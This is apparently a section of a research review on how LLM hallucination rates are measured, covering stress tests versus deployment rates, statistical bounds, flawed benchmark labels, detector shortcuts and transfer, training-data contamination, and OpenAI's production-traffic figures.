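Bullwinkel and colleagues deal with the absence of an attacker by widening the definition to cover harmless users who run into a failure by accident as well as people who mean to cause one. This is a reasonable way to decide what to test, and *Reality Check* (2025) similarly presents red teaming as a way to simulate real-world use. But testers who act as ordinary users still choose which questions to ask. Unless they know how often real users ask each kind, the failure rate they measure won't match the one in deployment.

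### Why single patches rarely work

A programmer can usually repair the faulty web form by changing a few lines of code, and that attack then stops working for everyone. A hallucination can rarely be traced to one specific place. A developer could add an instruction about Namibian restaurants in Savannah, but it would probably not help with a question about Mongolian restaurants in Tulsa.

Humanity's First Exam, a set of easy questions from Kelly and colleagues at Google, offers some evidence on this. The four questions in each group test the same skill with changed names, order or pictures. If a missing skill caused the failures, a model that failed one question in a group would usually fail the others. But in 61% to 85% of the groups where they failed any question, the top 12 models failed only one and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts.

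Different models often failed the same version of a question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although Kelly and colleagues had checked that it wasn't ambiguous. Small details of a question can evidently matter more than the general skill it tests, so it is hard to predict from one failure which other questions models will fail.

Chance also affects whether a tester finds a failure. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall on their strictest measure to questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest to questions it got wrong only sometimes. A tester who asks each question once will miss many of these intermittent failures.

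The contrast with ordinary software has exceptions. Scarfone and colleagues list race conditions among the flaws that penetration testers exploit, and these depend on timing, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. And some hallucinations share a cause that a developer can remove. Web search, for example, removed most of Claude Opus 4.5's errors on HalluHard's research questions. Changes to the whole system, such as adding search or teaching the model to abstain, are more promising than patching answers one at a time.

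### What a count of findings means

The number of hallucinations a test team reports depends partly on how long the testers worked, how skilled they were and where they chose to look. A team that reports 40 might have found them in 50 attempts or in 5,000, and it might have spent most of its time on a subject where the model failed early on. In the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers with limited time sometimes kept probing the same area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there, which could leave harder areas completely untested.

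Dividing by the number of attempts helps only if the attempts represent something definite. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets out this condition for attack success rates, the share of attacks that make a model misbehave. Comparing two rates requires defining the quantity they estimate and checking that the prompts are suitable for measuring it. The same requirements apply to hallucination rates on stress-test questions. If one company's testers ask about invented restaurants and another's ask about obscure case law, the difference between their rates is weak evidence about which product hallucinates more.

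Promptfoo's hallucination plugin checks for false statements and fabricated details, as well as irrelevant information and misreadings of the request. The last two are real faults, but an irrelevant sentence can be true, so a total that includes them isn't a hallucination rate in the usual sense.

### From a stress test to a rate in use

A model's error rate in deployment is the average of its error rates on each type of question, weighted by how often users ask that type. The table calculates this rate for one model in two products, using invented figures. The model gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong, 30% of niche ones and 10% of those with a false premise. Each type's contribution to the overall error rate is in percentage points.

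| Type of question | Error rate | Share of use, general assistant | Contribution | Share of use, research tool | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 94% | 0.94 | 59% | 0.59 |
| Niche | 30% | 5% | 1.50 | 40% | 12.00 |
| False premise | 10% | 1% | 0.10 | 1% | 0.10 |
| All questions | | 100% | 2.54 | 100% | 12.69 |

The same model gives a wrong answer to about 2.5% of questions in the general assistant and 12.7% in the research tool. On a stress test of 100 niche questions and 100 false-premise questions, it would make about 40 errors (20%), whichever product the buyer had in mind.

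The findings would also give a misleading picture of what to fix. False premises account for a quarter of the errors in the test (10 of 40), but only 4% of the errors in the general assistant. Eliminating these errors would lower the assistant's overall error rate from 2.54% to 2.44%, while halving the error rate on niche questions would lower it to 1.79%.

More than a third of the general assistant's errors come from ordinary questions, which the stress test leaves out. The error rate on these questions is low, but there are so many of them that a small mistake in estimating it matters. If it were 2% instead of 1%, the assistant's overall error rate would be about 3.5%. A company with a product like this would learn more from a large sample of ordinary questions than from a longer list of difficult ones.

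The calculation has its own weakness, because real questions don't come sorted into types. Someone has to decide how obscure a question must be to count as niche, and the niche questions in the test may be much harder than the ones customers ask. The 30% would then be wrong for the product even if the 5% were exactly right.

### When a test finds no failures

A penetration test that finds nothing doesn't prove that a system is secure, and a hallucination test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. Under certain conditions, though, it does limit how high the rate can be. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability $p$, the chance that it answers $n$ independent questions without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

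$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 questions without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A single error in 300 questions raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Errors that the grader misses weaken the result. If the grader catches only 90% of wrong answers, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 3.3/*n*.

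The rule also requires the questions to be independent. If 300 questions share one template and differ only in the restaurant's name, the model may get them all right or all wrong for the same reason, and they may provide little more evidence than a few varied questions. Asking one question 300 times gives a bound on the error rate for that question only.

Most importantly, the questions have to represent the use that the buyer cares about, such as a random sample of customers' requests. Items chosen for a stress test don't meet this condition. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen niche questions correctly, its error rate on that kind of question is probably below 1%. Such questions make up only 5% of the use of the general assistant above, and the result puts no upper bound on the error rate in the other 95%.

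A model's score on a hard test is a cautious lower bound on its score in real use if no real question is harder for the model than the test questions. But the questions a model gets wrong aren't always the ones people consider difficult. In NIST's pilot, the TV guide received a worse risk score in realistic use than when people were trying to make it fail.

### Humanity's First Exam

Unlike most stress tests, Humanity's First Exam repeats easy questions instead of looking for harder ones. Kelly and colleagues released it in November 2026, with results for 18 models.

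Each model answers every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculate the probability that four attempts, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. With $c$ correct answers out of six, it is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 5/15, or a third. The score for a group of four questions is the product of their individual scores, or the probability that all 16 answers, four per question, are correct. If the model gets one answer wrong on one question and none wrong on the other three, it scores a third for the whole group.

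The table shows how quickly small differences grow for some of the models.

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | All 16 attempts in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 81.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

If every attempt were independent, a model that was right 97.8% of the time would get all 16 attempts right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Companies can manage these errors more easily than the same number scattered at random, since testers can find the questions and keep the product from answering them.

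Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score on AA-Omniscience's difficult factual questions but ranks ninth of 18 on Humanity's First Exam. The two tests cover very different skills, and 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam come from misreading images. Refusals and unfinished answers, which count as failures, also account for about three points of Fable's shortfall. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that does well on hard questions will also do well on easy ones.

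Most of the 18 models gave at least one correct answer in all 136 groups. Kelly and colleagues report this as 100%, with a 95% interval that goes down to 97.3%. The rule of three gives a similar lower limit of 97.8%. The limits differ slightly because Kelly and colleagues use another formula and allow for error in both directions.

The questions are easy for people but not trivial. People working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each group, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed any that fewer than three of four people could solve. The best models scored higher on single attempts.

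The test is also closer to a stress test than it first appears. While writing it, Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a small panel got it wrong at least once. This probably makes the questions harder for models than equally simple everyday requests. But most of the 18 models came out after the writing had finished, so the questions weren't chosen because those models got them wrong.

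The results also depend on how much reasoning a product allows. GPT-6.2 Astra's score for all 16 attempts falls from 92.4% at the highest reasoning setting to 74.3% at the lowest one tested, so a company that uses the low setting to save money shouldn't rely on the higher score.

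## Experiments that test the benchmarks themselves

A benchmark score can change for reasons unrelated to how much a model hallucinates, such as a reworded question or a mistake in the answer key. Several research groups have measured these effects by repeating tests, rewording questions, correcting labels and trying hallucination detectors on other datasets. Some scores barely changed, but others changed enough to alter the models' ranking.

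### Repeating and rewording the questions

Yan and colleagues checked five well-known benchmarks for vision-language models, using 20 versions of nine open models.

- **POPE** asks yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture.
- **AMBER** has two parts. One asks yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and the scene. The other asks for a description and scores it with CHAIR, the share of the objects mentioned that aren't in the picture.
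- **OpenCHAIR** scores descriptions in a similar way, but isn't limited to a fixed list of objects.
- **MMHal** and **GAVIE** ask open questions about pictures, and a language model grades how badly each answer hallucinates.

The table shows how strongly each benchmark's original scores correlated with scores from a repeat using a different random seed, from a reworded version, and from human graders.

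| Benchmark | Repeated | Reworded | Human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes/no questions | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

POPE is almost perfectly repeatable (a correlation of 0.9996), but the correlation drops to 0.36 when the questions are reversed. A reversed question might ask whether there is *no* bicycle in the picture, which changes the right answer from yes to no. A model that sees the bicycle and understands the question should get both versions right.

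Qwen-VL-7B got 79.1% of the original questions right and 50.0% of the reversed ones. It answered yes to 32.5% of the original questions and 2.1% of the reversed ones. Half of the correct answers are yes and half are no, so a model that always answers no scores 50%. Otter, another open model, has the opposite bias and answered yes to 76% of the original questions and 80% of the reversed ones. Its accuracy fell from 66.1% to 46.1%.

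Bias may not explain the whole drop. Negative questions are harder to parse, and even people can disagree about what "no" means in reply to "Is there no bicycle?" Some of the errors could come from trouble with negation, which has little to do with hallucination. Either way, a POPE score partly reflects how a model handles yes/no questions. The models in this experiment are several years old, and newer ones may be less biased.

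In the description tests, rewording the prompt mostly changed the length of the answers. When asked to "Describe the image", one version of InstructBLIP wrote 105 words on average, and 15.1% of the objects it mentioned weren't in the image. When asked to "Provide a description of the image", it wrote about 10 words, and the share fell to 3.7%. Otter's answers grew from 47 words to 63, and its share rose from 10.2% to 12.8%. InstructBLIP therefore looks worse than Otter with the first prompt and much better with the second, although both prompts ask for the same thing.

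The top of a leaderboard can change between runs even when the correlation between them is high. GAVIE's two runs used the same questions and had a correlation of 0.91, but only two models made the top five both times. The correlation probably stayed high because the weakest models scored poorly in both runs, which is little help to someone choosing among the best ones.

The researchers also checked the test items and found that 16% of the POPE questions they sampled were invalid, as were 10% of AMBER's yes/no questions. Most of these faults came from labelling errors in COCO, the photograph collection both benchmarks draw on. Automatic scores and human graders disagreed most on the open-ended tests, partly because CHAIR and its variants count only mentions of objects that aren't in the image, so a description with the wrong colours can get a perfect score.

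Yan and colleagues then built their own benchmark, HQH, to avoid these problems. It has 4,000 open-ended questions about pictures, and people removed the faulty ones. The judge checks whether the main answer matches the reference and counts any other false claims, instead of giving an overall grade. This catches errors that accuracy alone would miss. For example, GLM-4V-9B gave slightly fewer wrong main answers than GPT-4o (32.1% against 33.0%) but added more false details, so its overall hallucination rate was higher (42.2% against 37.0%).

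HQH's scores correlated at 0.998 across repeated tests, 0.986 across reworded questions and 0.956 with human grading. These correlations are very high, but the researchers designed HQH after seeing where the other benchmarks failed, and they assessed it by their own criteria. GPT-4o was both the judge and the top-ranked model. Agreement with human graders also does not show that the scores hold in real use.

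### Errors in POPE's answer key

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) measured how much the labelling errors matter. POPE takes 500 COCO photographs and asks six questions about each, three about objects that COCO's annotators marked as present and three about objects they didn't. Its three versions differ in how they choose the absent objects: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The last version is the hardest because a model that sees a table, for instance, may assume there are chairs.

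Two people rechecked every picture and agreed on new labels. Of the questions officially answered "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Of the questions officially answered "no", only 1.7% had the wrong answer and 4.3% were ambiguous. Most of these errors involved something easy to miss, such as a person behind glass.

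Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the three versions. F1 combines the share of a model's yes answers that are correct with the share of the objects present that the model finds.

| Model | F1, original labels | Rank | F1, corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 |
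| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% | 2 | 94.1% | 3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3% | 7 | 89.8% | 16 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 |

InternVL2.5-26B answers yes to 54% of the questions, compared with 44% for the larger InternVL2.5-78B. The original labels counted a scooter as a motorcycle, so a model that answered yes was marked correct and a more careful model that answered no was marked wrong. Under those labels, the 78B model appeared to miss 254 of 1,500 objects, but with the corrected labels it missed 78 of about 1,180.

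The top 12 models were within 1.4 points of one another on the original labels. With so many doubtful labels, a buyer can infer almost nothing from a gap that small about which model is better.

The original labels also counted some hallucinations as correct answers. After the correction, most models said yes to absent objects almost twice as often on the version with randomly chosen objects. For InternVL2.5-26B, the count rose from 60 to 111. Correcting the labels doesn't make POPE much harder, though, and many models still get more than 90% right on both kinds of question.

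When a system is more accurate, label errors can outnumber its real errors. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions about a picture after a single look and examines the picture further before answering others. On POPE, 234 of its single-look answers were wrong according to the original labels. With the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were ambiguous and 56 were wrong. The corrections also raised the measured AUROC of the system's reliability score, which estimates whether an answer can be trusted, from 80.5% to 89.6% with one of the two models tested.

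Mistakes like these spread because benchmark builders often reuse existing data. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 42.6% took at least some items from earlier benchmarks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell whether a lead of a point or two is due to chance.

### Shortcuts in detector datasets

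Datasets for testing hallucination detectors can have a different flaw, in which an answer's wording reveals whether it is correct. HaluEval, one of the most widely used, includes 10,000 questions, each with a correct answer and a false one written by a language model. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, gives the example of a question about which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. The correct answer is just "Arthur's Magazine", while the false one is "First for Women was started first." A detector could learn that full sentences tend to be false, and so identify the false answer without any information about the magazines.

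*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 hallucination detection methods on six datasets, running all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on 11 other models. Many of the methods are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers inside a language model as it processes text, in the hope that these numbers differ when the model is making something up.

In four of the six datasets, the prompt contains both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. To see how much the wording alone reveals, the researchers built a control that has no access to the language model. It compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer, giving more weight to distinctive words. The table shows the control's AUROC beside those of two probes, SAPLMA (published in 2023) and DRIFT (designed by Hussain and Kantarcioglu).

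| Dataset | Both answers in the prompt | Text control | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal questions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu (medical) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | No | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The control's 0.98 on HaluEval means that a detector could score almost perfectly there by comparing text. It doesn't prove that any particular detector does so, especially as the control uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. A second experiment gives more direct evidence, because DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Llama wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions. Some of that drop may have another cause, since a model's own mistakes are probably subtler than false answers written on request. Even so, the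 0.96 is a poor guide to how DRIFT would perform on a real chatbot.

RAGTruth is closer to ordinary use. It contains answers that models wrote from retrieved documents and that human experts then checked. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, or about chance, but their full results include one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Most were close to 0.5. One reason may be that the model assigned nearly the same probability to the words in its unsupported statements as to those in its supported ones, with average log-probabilities that differed by less than 0.01.

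Other researchers have trained probes that do better on RAGTruth. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports that probes trained on RAGTruth scored between 0.64 and 0.70 on HaluEval's summaries, 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth's own summaries, where they must have scored at least 0.74. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth answers, 80% of them for training, and a larger training set might have helped.

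HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields, gave the most encouraging results. SAPLMA and DRIFT, retrained for each of the 12 models, both averaged 0.88. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions among ten sampled answers, averaged 0.56. But the text control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, so the wording reveals a good deal about the labels there too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that an automated judge assigned the labels, so a probe trained on them may partly learn to predict the judge's mistakes.

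Automatic labels are also a problem in other detector tests. Many label answers using ROUGE, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgement on 200 answers and found that ROUGE missed many of the hallucinations people identified. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on typical answers.

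### Moving a detector to another dataset

A company that buys a detector will use it on text that differs from the training data. Preiß simulated this by training detectors on one dataset and testing them on others. A Llama model judged whether answers contained false facts, and the detectors used its internal layers to predict when its judgment was wrong. The datasets were TruthfulQA, HaluEval and ReFact. ReFact contains 1,001 questions from the internet forum AskScience, and its answers are longer. Its false answers differ from the true ones in only a few words, such as "empty" instead of "full".

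Preiß's new detector designs had an average F1 of 0.72 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.43 on the other two. Four older designs averaged 0.64 and 0.43, so the new designs' advantage disappeared on unfamiliar data. These averages are somewhat inflated because Preiß left out training runs that failed completely, including nine of the ten on ReFact for each new design. Training on two datasets in turn helped one design slightly and made the other worse.

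A detector's score drops less when the new dataset is similar to the one used to train it. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a detector for the medical model BioMistral-7B scored 0.87 on its training dataset of labelled questions about research abstracts. It scored 0.76 on artificially generated questions of the same type, but 0.49 on questions from US medical licensing exams. All three datasets are medical, so a detector sold for "healthcare" might work on one hospital task and fail on another.

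Changing the language model can hurt a detector's accuracy just as much. *CHORD* (2026) includes a small pilot with three detectors and three language models of about the same size. Each detector did well on the model it was trained on but was nearly random on the others. This is consistent with the HaluBench results, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu retrained their probes for each model. The same method may suit many models, but a company that updates its chatbot's model would probably have to retrain the detector. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also warns against assuming that one detector will work in every field.

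Some newer detectors do much better on datasets they weren't trained on. In *TriLens* (2026), a detector averaged 0.91 on its training datasets and 0.85 on others, while SAPLMA fell from 0.78 to 0.68 in the same tests. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a detector trained on trivia questions averaged about 0.73 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. It scored 0.85 for one language model but about 0.71 to 0.73 for another. Detectors can clearly learn something that applies beyond their training data, but there is no safe way to guess how much of a published score will carry over.

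### When the hallucination rate changes

A detector usually scores each answer and flags those above a threshold that someone has to choose. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) shows how badly that choice can go wrong when hallucinations are much more common in one set of questions than in another. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, answered 50 questions from each of three benchmarks. They hallucinated in 93% of their answers on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions (real Google searches) and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren).

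Cherif tuned the thresholds of six detection methods on one set of questions and applied them to another. Thresholds tuned on TruthfulQA or Natural Questions seemed to transfer between the two, with an average F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on either set, but their F1 on ARC-Challenge was 0.06.

In fact, even the high scores are unimpressive. A detector that flags every answer catches all the hallucinations, and the share of its alarms that are correct equals the hallucination rate $p$. Its F1 is therefore

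$$F1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

The last column below shows what this useless detector would score.

| Questions | Hallucination rate | F1, threshold from another set | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 93% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions | 74% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.5% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The first two rows each use thresholds tuned on the other's questions, and the third applies to thresholds from either. On TruthfulQA and Natural Questions, flagging every answer would have done better than the average detector. The detectors appeared to succeed there because hallucination rates were high. On ARC-Challenge, where nearly every answer was right, most alarms were false.

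Cherif's recommendation to set a new threshold for each field is sensible, but it requires labelled examples. At a hallucination rate of 2.5%, someone would have to check about 4,000 answers to find 100 hallucinations. Cherif had only five hallucinations on ARC-Challenge. That rate is also surprisingly low for such small models, so the automatic marking may have missed some errors.

The direction of a method's scores may need adjusting as well as the threshold. Three of the six methods gave correct answers slightly higher suspicion scores than hallucinated ones, and Cherif reversed their scores before comparing them. A company without labelled answers wouldn't know to do this.

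### Public tests in training data

A model that was trained on a benchmark's questions and answers may repeat the answers from memory, so its measured hallucination rate will be lower than its rate on new questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this contamination happens. Training data may include copies of the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Developers may also deliberately add benchmark items to raise a leaderboard score.

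Searching the training data for exact copies of test items doesn't rule out contamination. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers paraphrased or translated test items to get past the usual filters. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on these items matched GPT-4's scores on the leaked benchmarks. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), even a fairly small number of copied or reworded items can inflate a score.

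Restricting access helps only partly. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that restricted items can still leak through datasets compiled from many sources, or through training on another model's output. It also cites a 2020 check for GPT-3 that flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks. Such a flag shows that the text overlaps with the training data, not that the model memorised the answers.

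Most of this evidence comes from general benchmarks. TruthfulQA shows signs of contamination, but it is unclear how many points contamination takes off a typical hallucination rate. The effect should be largest for short questions with fixed answers and smaller for long conversations like HalluHard's. Even when a test generates new questions, as HalluLens does, developers can train on questions of the same type.

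### Whether tests agree with one another

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 53 models and 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

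Model rankings on BBQ, a test of social bias, were more similar to rankings on the reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning, without making it less biased.

The study isn't specifically about hallucination, but hallucination benchmarks are likely to agree weakly too, since their definitions and formats vary so much. Weak agreement doesn't show which benchmark is wrong, because two benchmarks may use different but equally reasonable definitions.

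Moving from one test to another should be easier than moving from a test to real use. Both tests have complete questions, fixed instructions and reference answers, and researchers often change only the dataset or only the model. In deployment, the questions, the wording, the documents and the hallucination rate can all differ from the test, and the model may change as well. In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026), the paper's detector transferred fairly well between models on the same dataset, but when both the model and the dataset changed, it did no better on average than the new model's own confidence in its answers.

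A detector or ranking that fails on a second benchmark is unlikely to be dependable in a product. Success is weaker evidence, because the two benchmarks may share a shortcut or the same faulty labels. For example, POPE and AMBER's yes/no questions both inherit labeling errors from COCO, so a model that benefits from those errors could do well on both.

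## Measurements on real user traffic

A company that runs a chatbot can test new models on its users' past conversations, and OpenAI has published several such measurements. Its models make far fewer errors on typical ChatGPT prompts than on tests like HalluHard, but the reported rates depend heavily on how OpenAI picks the conversations and counts the errors.

### Factual errors on ChatGPT prompts

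For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, OpenAI tested four models with web access on prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations". A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. The last row of the table gives the same models' results without web access on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions.

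| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 main | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 4.5% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 12.9% |
| Responses with at least one major error | 4.8% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA | 40% | 47% | 46% | 52% |

GPT-5 Thinking's error rate per claim was about a third of o3's. It made nearly as many correct claims per response, so the lower rate didn't come from saying much less. The figures imply that it made roughly one wrong claim every three responses. Only about one response in 21 contained a major error, so most of the mistakes were probably minor.

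GPT-5 Thinking also ranks first on SimpleQA, but SimpleQA scores poorly predict the size of the differences between models on the ChatGPT prompts. GPT-5 main, the faster model that handles most ChatGPT questions, does about as well as o3 on SimpleQA, yet o3 produced nearly twice as many responses with a major error as GPT-5 main on the ChatGPT prompts. Web access probably explains part of this, because SimpleQA without it tests what a model remembers, while the ChatGPT test also depends on how well a model searches.

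OpenAI titles its chart of these results "Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic", which is easy to misread as a count of errors that users received. The models appear to have generated new answers to the prompts for the test, so the rates estimate how often users would see errors. The hallucination section of the system card doesn't give the number of prompts or any margin of error.

To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. This is reassuring, but it comes from the company's own review.

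The 75% agreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing which claims people checked. If they checked a random sample and the grader had flagged 13% of it, as it did for GPT-4o, then 25% disagreement would mean that at least 12% of the sample was claims that the grader passed and people rejected. This doesn't fit well with OpenAI's finding that the grader catches more errors than people do. The sample probably contained an unusually high share of flagged claims, so agreement on ordinary claims could be much better than 75%.

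### Two sets of rates for the same model

OpenAI reported new figures four months later, when it released GPT-5.2. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers thousands of prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations, again with a web-connected grader. GPT-5 Thinking appears in both sets of results.

| Model and date of results | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
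|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between August and December, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate per claim fell by three quarters while its error rate per response rose by half. A real change in the model would normally move both rates in the same direction, so OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counts claims. For example, splitting each answer into smaller claims lowers the rate per claim even if the answers contain just as many mistakes.

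The December figures show a 27% fall in errors. They are more comparable than GPT-5.2's 0.8% and the 4.5% from August, which would give a fall of 82%. The December figures also show that GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

### Conversations that users had flagged

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (mid-2026) covers only ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI removes identifying details, has the new model answer, and measures how often the response contains any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

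OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same test. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the biggest improvements at the lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI was still using the test in October 2026, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

These conversations are real, but they are a stress sample because each was included after a model had already made an error in it. OpenAI warns that error rates on them should be much higher than in production and shouldn't be read as production rates. The sample also probably contains few mistakes of the kind that fool people, such as citing a real paper for something it doesn't show, because users can flag only the errors they notice.

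Selecting conversations this way can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get a fixed 5% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On a test containing only questions the first model got wrong, the first model would fail every question and the second would fail about 5%. Real models share many weaknesses, and OpenAI draws on conversations with several earlier models, so the actual effect should be much smaller, but it may still account for some of a new model's advantage over its predecessor.

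The second measure, whether a model repeats a flagged error, is more useful to engineers. It works like retesting a known weakness after a fix, and the conversations don't have to be typical.

Even the headline figure for such a test can be unstable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The post first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day the figures changed to 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening the original figures were back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. A difference of a few points can double or halve a rate of 4%, though it matters little for a score near 50%. Astra's rate was well below Sol's in both versions of the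 post.

Forlini doesn't name the test behind these rates. The hallucination section of Astra's system card describes only the flagged conversations, so those conversations are the most likely source. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers Forlini interviewed, pointed out that the card doesn't even give the number of test items.

### One model on different tests

Published hallucination rates for the same model can differ widely. GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 38.2% on HalluHard with web search, nearly 50 times the 0.8% of claims that Aigazine reports for the ChatGPT-like prompts.

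| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-like prompts | Claims | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT-like prompts | Responses with a major error | 5.8% |
| HalluHard coding, with search | Responses | 15.8% |
| HalluHard law, with search | Cited claims | 35.6% |
| HalluHard medicine, with search | Cited claims | 48.8% |
| HalluHard research, with search | Cited claims | 52.6% |

Counting responses instead of claims raises the hallucination rate on the ChatGPT-like prompts sevenfold. HalluHard's average mixes the two units, so it isn't properly comparable with either figure. Its coding rate, which is counted by response, is less than three times the response rate on the ChatGPT-like prompts. Its other three fields are counted by claim and average 45.7%, which is 57 times the ChatGPT-like claim rate of 0.8%, so the counting unit doesn't explain why HalluHard's claim rates are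 so high.

HalluHard's citation requirement explains more of the difference, because OpenAI's grader checks only whether a claim is true. If a model correctly writes that aspirin reduces fever but cites a trial about heart attacks, the claim passes OpenAI's test but fails HalluHard's. Most of the failed claims in answers to the research questions cited a real paper that didn't support them, and some of those claims were probably true.

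HalluHard's questions are also specialised and often obscure, whereas OpenAI lists writing, coding and health among the most common uses of ChatGPT. A request to improve a cover letter gives a model few chances to get a fact wrong, and a question about a common illness is easier than one about a paper that has been cited ten times.

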